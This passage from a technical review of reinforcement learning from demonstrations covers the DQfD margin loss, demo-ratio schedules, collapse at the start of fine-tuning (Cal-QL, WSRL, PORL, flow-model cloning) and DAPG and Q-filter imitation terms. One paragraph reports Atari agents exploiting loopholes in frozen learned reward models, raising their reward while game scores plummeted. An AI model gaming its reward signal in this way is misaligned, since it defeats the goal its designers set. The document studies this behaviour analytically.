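Demonstrations helped greatly in four of the nine games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q-Bert. Using only 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, gave a significant improvement. In Enduro, a driving game, demonstrations hurt performance. The human had played it poorly, and the agents outscored the human in every version of the experiment, so the demonstrations were pulling the agents towards worse play.

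Ibarz and colleagues therefore tried phasing out the margin loss during training. Enduro scores rose, as they had hoped, but performance dropped in games that depend on demonstrations, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. This is close to the test that the original DQfD experiments lacked, because the margin loss was removed only during reward fine-tuning. It is the best evidence that the loss can protect demonstrated behaviour at that stage. However, they describe the result in two sentences, without scores, in a list of ideas that didn't work. The loss may also have mattered more because the agent was trained on a learned reward rather than an accurate one.

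The learned reward could be badly wrong. To test it, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised their reward from the model while their game scores plummeted. Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation in the normal procedure, where judges compared new clips throughout training and could mark such behaviour down as soon as it appeared.

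These are three of the four games in which demonstrations helped most, but the scale of the rewards may explain why the margin loss wouldn't keep an agent close to the human's play. Ibarz and colleagues adjusted the learned rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and they used a margin of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that earned 0.1 per step would be worth $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$, ten times the margin. The margin loss also applies only to states in the recordings, and an agent exploiting a loophole may be far from those states.

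Human judges also introduced errors. The score in Montezuma's Revenge doesn't penalise death, but the judges marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points.

Ibarz and colleagues blanked out the on-screen score, but accidentally did so in slightly different places in the recorded demonstrations and in the agent's own games. As a result, the agent's score fell to zero in the games where it relied most on demonstrations. This revealed another weakness, that a demonstration can guide the agent only if the network treats the recorded states and the agent's own states as similar.

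### Removing the demonstrations on a schedule

Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020), in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, went further and withdrew the demonstrations themselves. Their agent, ForgER, pretrains with DQfD's losses on demonstrations alone. During reward fine-tuning, the demo ratio then falls to zero. In the simplest version, the ratio in episode $k$ is

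$$\rho(k) = 1 - \min\left(1, \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the episode in which the demonstrations run out. Since the margin loss applies only to demonstrations, it disappears with them.

Skrynnik and colleagues tested several schedules for phasing out demonstrations on a lunar landing task, averaging ten runs for each. With good demonstrations, the agent's score dipped briefly as the demonstration ratio approached zero, and rose well above the demonstrator's only after the agent had stopped using demonstrations. But when they removed the demonstrations immediately after pretraining, the agent failed to learn. When the demonstrations were recordings of crashed landings, removing them sooner gave better results.

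Skrynnik and colleagues argue that the margin loss teaches the agent to act like the expert but makes it generalise worse. In a Minecraft task where the agent chops wood, ForgER collected 62 units and DQfD 49. Maps of which parts of the image influenced each network suggested that DQfD was responding to blocks unrelated to trees. ForgER's TD loss was also about half of DQfD's, which they took as further evidence of overfitting. But removing a loss that competes with the TD loss should lower the TD loss even without overfitting.

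ForgER's gains also can't show that the margin loss was at fault, because the demonstrations disappeared at the same time. Isolating the effect of the margin loss would take an agent that kept the demonstrations but dropped the loss. Ibarz and colleagues trained roughly such an agent, and it got worse in the hardest games.

The results may differ because the tasks give rewards at different rates. The lunar lander gets informative rewards throughout a flight, so once it can fly reasonably well, its own experience is enough. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, and an agent that strays from the human's route may get no signal to bring it back. If this is right, it is best to withdraw the loss once the agent regularly earns rewards by itself, and a fixed schedule can only approximate that point.

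### The margin loss since 2024

*Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, Uruç and James, 2024) brought the margin loss back to robotics by turning continuous movements into lists of actions. Its agent, CQN, divides the range of each joint's movement into five intervals and picks the one with the highest value. It then divides that interval the same way, for three rounds in total. This gives 125 possible movements per joint, and the margin loss can apply to the choice made in each round.

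CQN has no pretraining, and half of each batch comes from demonstrations. Unlike DQfD, it also labels its own successful episodes as demonstrations. As these accumulate, the human's share of the demonstrations shrinks, and the margin loss gradually comes to favour whatever has worked. CQN did better than the actor-critic agents in a comparison on 20 simulated tasks, but those agents also had an imitation loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much the margin loss contributed.

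The 2025 driving agent that gradually drops its demonstrations also uses a margin loss, but other recent agents have replaced it. One of the baselines in *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) applies cross-entropy in both pretraining and fine-tuning. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) instead biases the Q-values towards the reward expected from the demonstrations.

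In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) criticise agents that only put demonstrations in the buffer, because many of them need millions of steps to match a policy that behavioural cloning could have provided at the start, even if they surpass it later. Their robot agent, XQCfD, pretrains both the actor and the critic, and uses a KL penalty to keep the actor near the cloned policy. An agent may therefore reach a high final score without a supervised loss, but still miss the good start that one would have given it.

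| Agent | Pretraining | Demonstrations during fine-tuning | Supervised loss or penalty during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD (2017) | Yes | Permanent | Margin loss |
| DDPGfD (2017) | Unclear | Permanent | None |
| Ape-X DQfD (2018) | No | 25% of each batch | Margin loss, best recording only |
| DQfD with learned reward (2018) | Yes | Permanent | Margin loss |
| R2D3 (2019) | No | Often best at 1/256 | None |
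| ForgER (2020) | Yes | Reduced to zero | Margin loss, until demonstrations end |
| CQN (2024) | No | 50% of each batch | Margin loss |
| XQCfD (2026) | Yes | 50% of each batch | KL penalty |

### Measuring resemblance to the demonstrator

Few of these experiments measured how closely the trained agent still followed the demonstrations. *Adaptive action supervision in reinforcement learning from real-world multi-agent demonstrations* measured this for simulated footballers trained on the movements of professional players. It reports the distance between the agents' paths and the real players' paths, using dynamic time warping to align paths that differ in speed.

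In a task with four attackers and eight defenders, DQfD earned no reward before or after fine-tuning, and its distance from the real players grew from 3.35 to 3.78. An agent trained with cross-entropy instead of the margin loss went from 0 to 6 points of reward while its distance fell from 4.54 to 3.27, so reward training can bring an agent closer to its demonstrators. A short distance is still poor evidence of imitation, because an agent that had never seen the demonstrations ended at 3.24. In a smaller game with two attackers, the cross-entropy agents scored by passing and shooting from where they stood, without making the real players' run towards goal.

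## Why does performance collapse when reward training begins, and must the demonstrations be kept?

An agent can lose most of its pretrained skill at the start of reward fine-tuning, even in states it visits all the time, so interference between states can't be the whole explanation. Often the main cause is that the critic assigns the wrong values to actions the agent starts to try, and the policy shifts to suit those values before experience has corrected them. Supervised training can also cause a collapse if it continues after the demonstrations are gone, because the agent then imitates itself. Designers who deal with both problems don't need to keep the demonstrations, and some agents learn better without them.

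### A cloned policy with an untrained critic

Behavioural cloning produces a policy but no critic, so the simplest way to continue with an actor-critic method is to add a critic with random weights. *COG* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer and take out an object. When a cloned policy was fine-tuned with soft actor-critic, its success rate was zero at the start of training and recovered slowly, with wide differences between the three training runs. In harder versions, where an open drawer or another object was in the way, the robot still performed poorly after more than 5,000 new episodes.

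Singh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the critic's random initialisation. The actor changes its action in whatever direction raises the critic's value, and at first that direction is unrelated to the task. Suppose a task requires a gripper to close within 1 cm of the right spot, and the cloned policy succeeds. If the critic's random values rise towards the left, the actor moves its grasp left until it misses every time. Every reward is then zero, and the critic correctly learns that all the grasps it sees are worthless. Its values become flat, so nothing directs the actor back to where it began.

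The same robot reached a success rate of over 90% when Singh and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned it with CQL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains a critic. This comparison is confounded because the CQL policy was already better before fine-tuning, when it took the object out of a closed drawer in 68% of trials and their cloned policies did so in about a quarter.

More direct evidence comes from Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*. Their method, PORL, also starts with a random critic, but keeps the policy fixed during an initial stage while the critic learns. In this stage the policy acts in the environment, with an occasional random action for variety, and the critic trains on the results. Without this stage, the agent failed completely on hard tasks. With 5,000 steps of it, the agent did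 better, but the best results required more. On three robot tasks where training began from cloned policies, performance still dropped at first but recovered quickly. A random critic therefore harms performance mostly when it is used to update the policy before it has learned anything.

### A critic whose values are too low

Offline reinforcement learning trains a critic along with the policy, but this critic can be misleading in another way. As with DQfD, the recordings don't show what untried actions are worth, and the critic may overrate them. CQL therefore adds a penalty to the TD loss:

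$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

Minimising the conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalty lowers the values of the actions the policy prefers and raises those of the recorded actions. Singh and colleagues used a variant that, for a finite set of actions, is exactly the cross-entropy loss that ADET used in place of DQfD's hinge loss. As a side effect, both keep lowering the values of untried actions.

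*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) tests such an agent in a simulated pick-and-place task. At the end of pretraining, CQL's value estimates were far below the true returns. When fine-tuning began, the estimates jumped and the success rate fell. The success rate recovered as the estimates moved into the range of the true returns.

They argue that performance collapses because the critic learns new values on the true scale while its old values are on a lower one. Suppose the pretrained action in some state is worth 0.8, but the critic gives it 0.1. The agent tries another action that is worth 0.4, and TD learning raises that action's value towards 0.4. The critic now values the new action about four times as highly as the pretrained one, although it is only half as good, so the actor switches to it. This would happen even if the critic had ranked the recorded actions perfectly.

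Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated with respect to a reference policy $\mu$ if, in every recorded state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] \ge V^\mu(s)$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the true value of following $\mu$ from state $s$. They use the policy that produced the data as the reference, so they can estimate $V^\mu$ from the recorded returns. Their algorithm, Cal-QL, changes one line of CQL. In the first term of the penalty it replaces $Q(s,a)$ with $\max(Q(s,a), V^\mu(s))$. Once a value falls below $V^\mu$, the maximum no longer depends on it, so the penalty stops lowering it.

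If the recorded behaviour in the example is worth 0.5, Cal-QL keeps the pretrained action's estimated value at about 0.5 or higher, so the action worth 0.4 no longer looks better, though one worth 0.6 still might. Calibration protects the agent from falling below the level of the recorded behaviour, but the agent can still lose some of the improvement it made on that behaviour in pretraining.

Removing the pessimism altogether is no solution. Nakamoto and colleagues split the agent's shortfall from the best possible value into two parts:

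$$V^* - V^\pi = \left(V^* - \max_a Q\right) + \left(\max_a Q - V^\pi\right)$$

Calibration limits the first part, which grows when values are too low. Pessimism limits the second, which grows when they are too high. The average scores on 11 simulated tasks, out of 100, fit this account:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 |
| IQL throughout | 50 | 69 |
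| CQL, then soft actor-critic | 42 | 29 |
| Cal-QL throughout | 44 | 90 |

All four methods kept the old data during fine-tuning. On one kitchen task, CQL improved from 71 to 75, but the agent that switched from CQL to soft actor-critic fell from 71 to 0. Keeping the data is therefore not enough to prevent a collapse.

How varied the pretraining data is also matters. Nakamoto and colleagues recorded a scripted controller walking a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, always from the same start to the same goal. After pretraining on this narrow dataset, CQL's value estimates were much too low, and its performance dropped at the switch to fine-tuning and never recovered. Cal-QL's performance did not drop. On a diverse dataset from the same maze, the two algorithms performed alike. Demonstrations from a few experts are usually closer to the narrow dataset.

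### The downward spiral

Zhou and colleagues used a kitchen robot to distinguish unlearning from forgetting, and they fine-tuned it without its old data. CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0% success in this setting, but both worked as intended when they continued to train on the old data.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Cal-QL with old data making up 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% of each batch. With less old data, the critic's values on that data drifted further and its TD errors there were larger. Its errors on new data stayed small in every case, so the training loss alone would not have revealed the problem.

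The values on new data also fell at the start, which Zhou and colleagues call a "downward spiral". The TD target for a new step is $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, and pretraining has often pushed the value of the next action down. If the true value of that action is 0.8 but the critic estimates 0.1, then with no immediate reward and a discount of 0.99 the target is 0.099 instead of 0.79. The critic fits this target, and the low value then enters the targets of earlier steps. An algorithm that stays pessimistic during fine-tuning also keeps lowering the values of unseen actions. The policy has already changed by the time the values recover.

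This is compatible with Nakamoto and colleagues' account, in which new actions look too good, though the two sound like opposites. New steps that lead quickly to a real reward raise the agent's value estimates, while those whose targets depend on old estimates lower them. Either way, the ranking of actions comes to depend on which values the agent has updated so far.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, WSRL, starts with a warm-up in which the pretrained policy acts for 5,000 steps without changing, and these steps go into an otherwise empty replay buffer. Both networks then train with soft actor-critic, without pessimism and without the old dataset. To limit errors from frequent updates, WSRL trains ten critics at once and normalises the activity inside each network. Performance still dips but recovers quickly, and in seven tasks WSRL outperformed the other methods that had no old data. In the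 three environments where they tested WSRL without the warm-up, it learned less well or much less reliably.

Replacing those 5,000 steps with the same number from the old dataset worked less well. This makes sense because the critic has to estimate the value of the states and actions that the pretrained policy produces, and the old dataset may contain different ones.

WSRL also worked on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 minutes of practice, including 11 minutes of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. But the pretraining data came from an earlier reinforcement learning run, so the experiment did not test pretraining on human demonstrations.

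### Does keeping the data slow the agent down?

RLPD, an algorithm that Ball and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips pretraining, so there is no pretrained policy to lose. An untrained agent starts practising at once, drawing half of every batch from the old dataset and half from its own experience. This is a much larger share of old data than R2D3's best demo ratio. The old data can influence the agent throughout training, but the agent starts out incompetent.

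In three environments, Zhou and colleagues found that RLPD learned faster than a pretrained Cal-QL agent that kept its data, and they conclude that retained data hurts later learning. That comparison alone doesn't support the conclusion, since RLPD kept the same data and still learned quickly. The slower agent also kept its pessimism, which may be what slowed it. Their better evidence is that WSRL did worse when it retained the old dataset than when it used only a warm-up. WSRL also usually outperformed RLPD. On the peg task, a robot system built on RLPD had no successes in 20 trials after 50 minutes.

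Xiao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with and without old data, and found that dropping the data generally raised the average score but made the results more variable.

How an agent samples old data may matter as much as whether the agent keeps it. Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, drew batches uniformly from a buffer of old and new steps. With a million old steps in the buffer, only about 5% of a batch would be new after 50,000 steps of practice. They therefore discarded 95% of the old data at random, which raises that share to half. Keeping all the old data hurt performance, even when much of it came from an expert. RLPD avoids this problem without discarding anything, because it always draws half of each batch from old data and half from new.

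### When a policy imitates itself

Performance can collapse even with a well-behaved critic. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found a collapse that begins in the policy. They studied agents that use a flow model, a network that turns random noise into actions. A flow model can produce quite different actions in the same state, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A simple Gaussian policy spreads its actions around a single average, which in this example might lead straight into the obstacle.

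In IFQL, one of their agents, a flow model proposes 32 or 64 actions and the agent takes the one with the highest critic value. The flow model learns by cloning recorded actions before fine-tuning, and the standard version keeps cloning once fine-tuning begins. This pulls the model towards the recorded behaviour as long as the old data remain. Once they are gone, the model can clone only the agent's own actions.

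A made-up example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the flow model gives action B a probability of 5%, so that a set of 32 proposals includes B 81% of the time. The critic rates action A higher, so the agent takes A whenever it is proposed, and its recent experience contains almost no B. Cloning that experience might reduce B's probability to 0.1%, and the proposals would then include B only 3% of the time. If further training corrects the critic so that it rates B higher, the agent will rarely be able to choose B. With a frozen flow model, the proposals would still include B 81% of the time.

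Islam and colleagues pretrained their agents for a million updates, discarded the data and fine-tuned for a million steps. They stopped cloning at different points and measured final success in two simulated tasks:

| Steps of fine-tuning before cloning stopped | Arranging two cubes | Ant soccer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
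| Never stopped | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Stopping cloning at once was clearly best. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because Islam and colleagues don't say which algorithm produced these figures. For another agent, FQL, they report 0.977 on the cube task with cloning off and 0.000 with it on.

When cloning continued, the flow model's errors on held-out recordings rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps. Its actions became less varied, and the agent explored a smaller area. The critic then got worse at telling steps in high-scoring recordings apart from steps in low-scoring ones. The cloning loss doesn't train the critic, so cloning could only have harmed the critic through the narrower experience the agent collected.

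Varying the weight of the cloning loss from a tenth to ten times its usual value didn't prevent the collapse. This isn't surprising for IFQL, because cloning is the flow model's only loss and the optimiser, Adam, rescales updates by the size of recent gradients, which largely cancels any change of weight. Resetting the optimiser didn't help either. Filling the buffer with 25,000 steps from the pretrained policy kept performance above zero, but stopping the cloning still gave much better results.

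Freezing works only under certain conditions. When Islam and colleagues replaced IFQL's flow model with a Gaussian policy, performance flatlined even without cloning. ReBRAC, which also uses a Gaussian policy, collapsed with or without its cloning penalty. FQL acts through a second network, which learns to choose high-valued actions close to those of its frozen flow model. When the researchers removed the pull towards the flow model's actions, FQL's success fell to zero.

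The same collapse occurred on two robot tasks with 300 recorded demonstrations from six human operators of varying skill. IFQL and FQL both failed when cloning continued without the recordings, but improved when cloning stopped. DQfD avoids the collapse because it never discards its demonstrations and never applies the margin loss to its own steps. AlphaGo had already used something like the frozen model. Its imitation network stayed unchanged and proposed moves, and a search chose among them.

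A network with new weights can preserve the pretrained behaviour. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains a fresh network to copy the pretrained policy before fine-tuning. On a running task with data from random behaviour, the method scored 46.3, compared with 14.7 for unfreezing the pretrained weights. Pretraining can apparently leave a network hard to train further, though a result from random data is weak evidence about skilled demonstrations.

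### Is a pretrained critic worth having?

Although a bad critic does a lot of harm, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) found in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* that pretraining one on the demonstrations gave little or no benefit. They fine-tuned the same cloned policies on six robot tasks with either a pretrained or a randomly initialized critic. The pretrained critic sometimes slowed learning, and where it gave an early lead, the lead disappeared.

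They argue that pretraining teaches the critic to predict the reward from taking an action and then continuing with the old policy, whereas fine-tuning needs a prediction of the reward from continuing with a better one. To test this, they trained a policy to nearly 100% success and then trained its critic fully. Even this critic's preferences between actions differed somewhat from those of critics that had learned through practice. A second problem is that a single cloned policy produces very similar actions, so its critic learns which states are good but hardly anything about which action is better.

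Xiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by pairing one pretrained policy, which scored 48 on a simulated running task, with four different critics. One critic came from the policy's own offline pretraining, and the others came from agents that had learned by practice and scored 12, 42 and 52. The policy improved faster and reached a higher final score with each of the three practice-trained critics than with the offline one. With the critic from the weakest agent, the policy's score dropped at first but soon recovered. After 500,000 steps, the offline critic still undervalued actions unlike those in its data.

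A random critic caused the collapse in *COG*, but it can do less damage in Dong and colleagues' method. There, the base policy learns only by imitation, so the critic's errors never change its weights. A second network proposes edits of at most 0.1 to each component of an action, and the agent picks the highest-valued of eight base actions and their edited versions. Even a random critic can therefore choose only among actions close to the base policy's own. The buffer also starts with the demonstrations, and half of each batch comes from them, so the critic trains on successful behaviour from its first update.

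Their study shows that a pretrained critic is unnecessary under these protections, but it doesn't show that a randomly initialized one is safe without them. The explanation is incomplete, because critic pretraining also failed to help when they used RLPD with 20 updates per step, and RLPD doesn't normally limit the policy to small edits. The retained data and the frequent critic updates may have been enough protection.

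Pretrained critics can still be useful. Zhou and colleagues found that a pretrained critic sped up learning in maze tasks, where the old data covered many routes, but made little difference in kitchen and robot-hand tasks, where the data were narrower. WSRL did poorly when Xiao and colleagues ran it without a pretrained critic. Its warm-up only collects data, so an untrained critic would start to change the policy before learning from that data.

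Dong and colleagues also make better use of the demonstrations by cloning several policies from them, letting each one act, and putting all the results in the buffer. On average, this performed 26% better than critic pretraining. With the total amount of experience held fixed, more policies generally gave better results, so the variety of the warm-up data matters as well as its quantity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, also do without an offline critic. They keep the pretrained policy and briefly warm up a new critic.

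### Keeping a cloning term during fine-tuning

Another way to limit the damage from a poor critic is to keep charging the policy for departing from recorded actions. Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained the policy to maximise

$$\bar{Q}(s,\pi(s)) - w\,(\pi(s)-a)^2$$

where $a$ is the action stored in the buffer, $\bar{Q}$ is the critic's value divided by the batch average, and $w$ is the weight of the cloning term. With $w$ fixed at 0.4, as in pretraining, there was no sudden drop, but the agent learned very slowly. With $w = 0$, a simulated hopping robot collapsed at once if it had pretrained on data from a moderately good agent, with or without expert data added. After pretraining on random behaviour, however, $w = 0$ worked well, since there was little skill to protect.

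No single weight suited every task, so they adjusted it during training:

$$\Delta w = K_P\,(R_{\text{avg}} - R_{\text{target}}) + K_D \max(0,\; R_{\text{avg}} - R_{\text{current}})$$

The constants $K_P$ and $K_D$ set the speed of adjustment. While the agent's recent average score is below a target, the $K_P$ term reduces $w$ and gives the agent more freedom. If the latest episode scores below the recent average, the $K_D$ term raises $w$. On four tasks with a simulated hand and expert data, performance collapsed immediately without a cloning term but didn't collapse with the adaptive version. The method needs a sensible target score, which may be unknown for a new task.

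Xiao and colleagues added a cloning term to PORL, which has no old data, to pull the policy towards actions in the replay buffer. Cloning the whole buffer removed the early drop but could hold down the final score. Cloning only the latest 20,000 steps made performance rise faster and then crash.

This fits Islam and colleagues' account. The whole buffer includes steps from PORL's preliminary stage, when the pretrained policy was still acting, so cloning the whole buffer preserves some of the original behaviour. The latest 20,000 steps soon contain only the agent's recent behaviour. A cloning term can therefore stabilise the start of fine-tuning without the original demonstrations, but only if the buffer still holds examples of the behaviour worth keeping.

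### Which conditions predict a collapse?

No single factor decides the outcome, as these cases show:

| Agent | Old data during fine-tuning | Critic at the switch | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, then soft actor-critic (kitchen) | Kept | Pessimistic | None | Fell from 71 to 0 |
| CQL (kitchen) | Dropped | Pessimistic | None | Fell to nearly 0 |
| WSRL | Dropped | Pretrained | Warm-up data | Dipped, then improved |
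| PORL | Dropped | Random | Critic trained first | Dipped, then improved |
| Dong and colleagues' agents | Half of each batch | Random | Small edits to actions | Did about as well as with a pretrained critic |
| IFQL with cloning | Dropped | Pretrained | None | Collapsed |
| IFQL without cloning | Dropped | Pretrained | Frozen flow model | Improved |

In terms of data, the risk of collapse is highest when the demonstrations are narrow, rewards are rare and the agent starts with no experience from its pretrained policy. Discarding the demonstrations makes collapse worse for an unprotected agent, but WSRL and PORL show that a warm-up can replace them. This works only if the pretrained policy is worth protecting. When the policy is very weak, Xiao and colleagues advise against PORL and recommend methods such as RLPD instead.

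Performance is at risk of collapsing when a critic with random or badly scaled values can change the policy freely from the first update. A designer can check the scale in advance by letting the frozen policy act for a few thousand steps and comparing its actual returns with the critic's predictions. If the predictions are far too low, the critic needs more training before the policy changes. This check can't detect errors about actions the frozen policy never takes, which is a reason to add some random actions, as PORL does.

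Continued cloning is dangerous for the policy when the agent's recent actions are the only ones left to copy. Having a Gaussian policy predicts collapse less reliably than Islam and colleagues' results suggest, because WSRL fine-tunes Gaussian policies successfully without old data. Islam and colleagues tested their large warm-up only with flow models, so their Gaussian agents may have needed a warm-up rather than a more flexible policy.

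## How are imitation losses combined with policy updates?

Designers usually add the imitation loss to the reward objective and train the policy on the weighted sum. Both terms push the policy in the same direction while the demonstrated actions are better than the agent's own, but once the agent has found better actions, the imitation loss pulls it back towards the demonstrated ones. Some designers therefore reduce the weight of the imitation loss over time. Others apply the loss only where a critic rates the demonstrated action above the agent's own, or keep it throughout training despite this drawback.

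### One objective, two gradients

The joint objective is the expected reward plus a weight $\lambda$ times the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Leaving the discounting aside, its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

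where $A$ is the action's advantage over the policy's average in that state. The supervised part has the same form as the reward part, except that every demonstrated action gets a fixed advantage of $\lambda$, however well or badly it turns out. Both parts make a demonstrated action more likely if it is better than the policy's average, and they conflict if it is worse. In recorded states that the agent no longer visits, only the supervised part acts, which is how it can preserve unused skills.

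Take the two actions from the margin loss example, a demonstrated one worth 10 and a rival worth 10.5. A softmax policy chooses the demonstrated action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the two actions' scores. The slopes of the two parts with respect to $z$ are

$$-0.5\,p(1-p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda(1-p)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, they compare as follows:

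| Probability of the demonstrated action | Reward part | Supervised part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.045 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | +0.050 | −0.075 |
| 0.2 | −0.080 | +0.080 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.005 | +0.099 | +0.094 |

The two parts cancel at $p = \lambda/0.5 = 0.2$. The agent therefore keeps choosing the worse action on a fifth of its visits, however long it trains. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 or more, it would end up always choosing the demonstrated action.

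The supervised part is computed from the recording, so it keeps pushing the policy toward the demonstrated action whatever the agent does. This push is strongest when the action is least likely. The reward part fades as the action becomes rare, because the agent gets reward evidence against the action only when it takes it. The supervised part's persistence helps when the demonstrator was right. If the two values were swapped and $p$ were 0.01, the reward part would contribute only +0.005, and nearly all of the push back toward the good action would come from the supervised part.

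For continuous actions, designers usually penalise the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, which is equivalent to maximising the log-likelihood of a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread. The policy's action then ends up somewhere between the demonstrated action and the best one, and an action halfway between two good movements may be worse than either.

### Why on-policy methods can't just replay demonstrations

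Unlike DQfD's TD loss, a policy gradient must weight each of the demonstrator's actions by the importance ratio $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)/\mu(a \mid s)$, where $\mu$ is now the demonstrator's policy.

When the demonstrator is human, the probability $\mu$ of each demonstrated action is usually unknown. *Guided Exploration with Proximal Policy Optimization using a Single Demonstration* (2020) replays recordings inside PPO and sets $\mu$ to 1 for every recorded action. The weight is then the agent's probability of that action. If this is 1%, the update shrinks to a hundredth of its size, so the agent learns least from the actions it is least likely to discover alone. Weights can also be very large when $\mu$ is small. If the demonstrator takes an action 1% of the time and the agent takes it 90% of the time, the weight is 90.

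Correcting for a whole sequence means multiplying the weights of its steps. If the agent gives each of 100 recorded actions a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proves for a simple example that the variance of such products grows exponentially with the number of steps. If one policy splits 60–40 between two actions and the other splits 40–60, the variance after 100 steps is about 5 million, although the policies are fairly similar.

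Engineers can cap the importance weights, but doing so over whole sequences can introduce significant bias, according to *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016). An explicit imitation term needs no such weights because it adds a preference for the recorded actions instead of using the demonstrations to estimate the reward gradient.

### DAPG: a weight that decays

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated hand with 24 joints. Their algorithm, DAPG, clones the demonstrations and then fine-tunes with an on-policy method, using the gradient

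$$g = g_{\text{reward}} + w \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $g_{\text{reward}}$ is the ordinary policy gradient, computed from the agent's fresh experience, and $D$ is the set of demonstrations. The natural choice for $w$ would be the advantage of the demonstrated action, which would turn negative for a bad one. But calculating it would take extra trials or further assumptions, so they used

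$$w = \lambda_0\,\lambda_1^k\,A_{\max}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in the agent's fresh experience, $k$ counts training iterations, $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0.95$. Including $A_{\max}$ ties the weight to the size of the rewards. The factor $\lambda_1^k$ halves about every 14 iterations and is down to 8% after 50. In the two-action example, the demonstrated action's final probability would shrink with $\lambda$, so the better action would eventually win.

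Cloning alone usually failed. In the hammering task, the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Rajeswaran and colleagues argue that using demonstrations only for initialisation wastes what they show about the later steps, because the agent still needs guidance on hitting the nail after it has learned to hold the hammer.

DAPG reached 90% success on four tasks after the equivalent of 3.3 to 6.1 hours of robot time, using 25 demonstrations per task and a reward only for success. Without demonstrations, the same reinforcement learning method needed 16 to 98 hours, even with a hand-designed reward for partial progress. With no demonstrations and a reward only for success, it learned just one task, turning a pen in the hand, which took 322 hours.

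DAPG's movements also looked more human, which suggests that some of the demonstrated style survived, although Rajeswaran and colleagues judged style by eye. Its policies also worked better with objects of unfamiliar size and mass. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used DAPG on real robot hands.

These comparisons combine the effects of cloning and the extra gradient. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2020) point out in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance* that cloning followed by ordinary policy gradient training did about as well as DAPG on three of the four tasks. The decaying extra gradient therefore mattered less than the overall speed-up suggests.

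### The Q-filter: cloning only where the critic agrees

A decaying weight treats all demonstrated actions alike. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) instead let the critic decide for each action. They trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks with an off-policy actor-critic method and 100 demonstrations, and used the cloning loss

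$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \|\pi(s_i) - a_i\|^2 \;\mathbf{1}\left[Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right]$$

The last factor, the Q-filter, switches the loss off wherever the critic assigns the agent's action at least as high a value as the human's. In the two-action example, an accurate critic would switch off the loss as soon as the policy favoured the rival action, and the agent would no longer be stuck at 20%.

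When only a finished tower earned a reward, the method stacked three blocks in 99% of trials. Cloning alone succeeded in 1%, as did cloning followed by reinforcement learning. Nair and colleagues attribute the failure of reinforcement learning after cloning to the untrained critic, which destroyed the pretrained policy in the first epoch. Training the critic beforehand on stored data didn't help without data from the current policy, which fits the later evidence for warm-up data.

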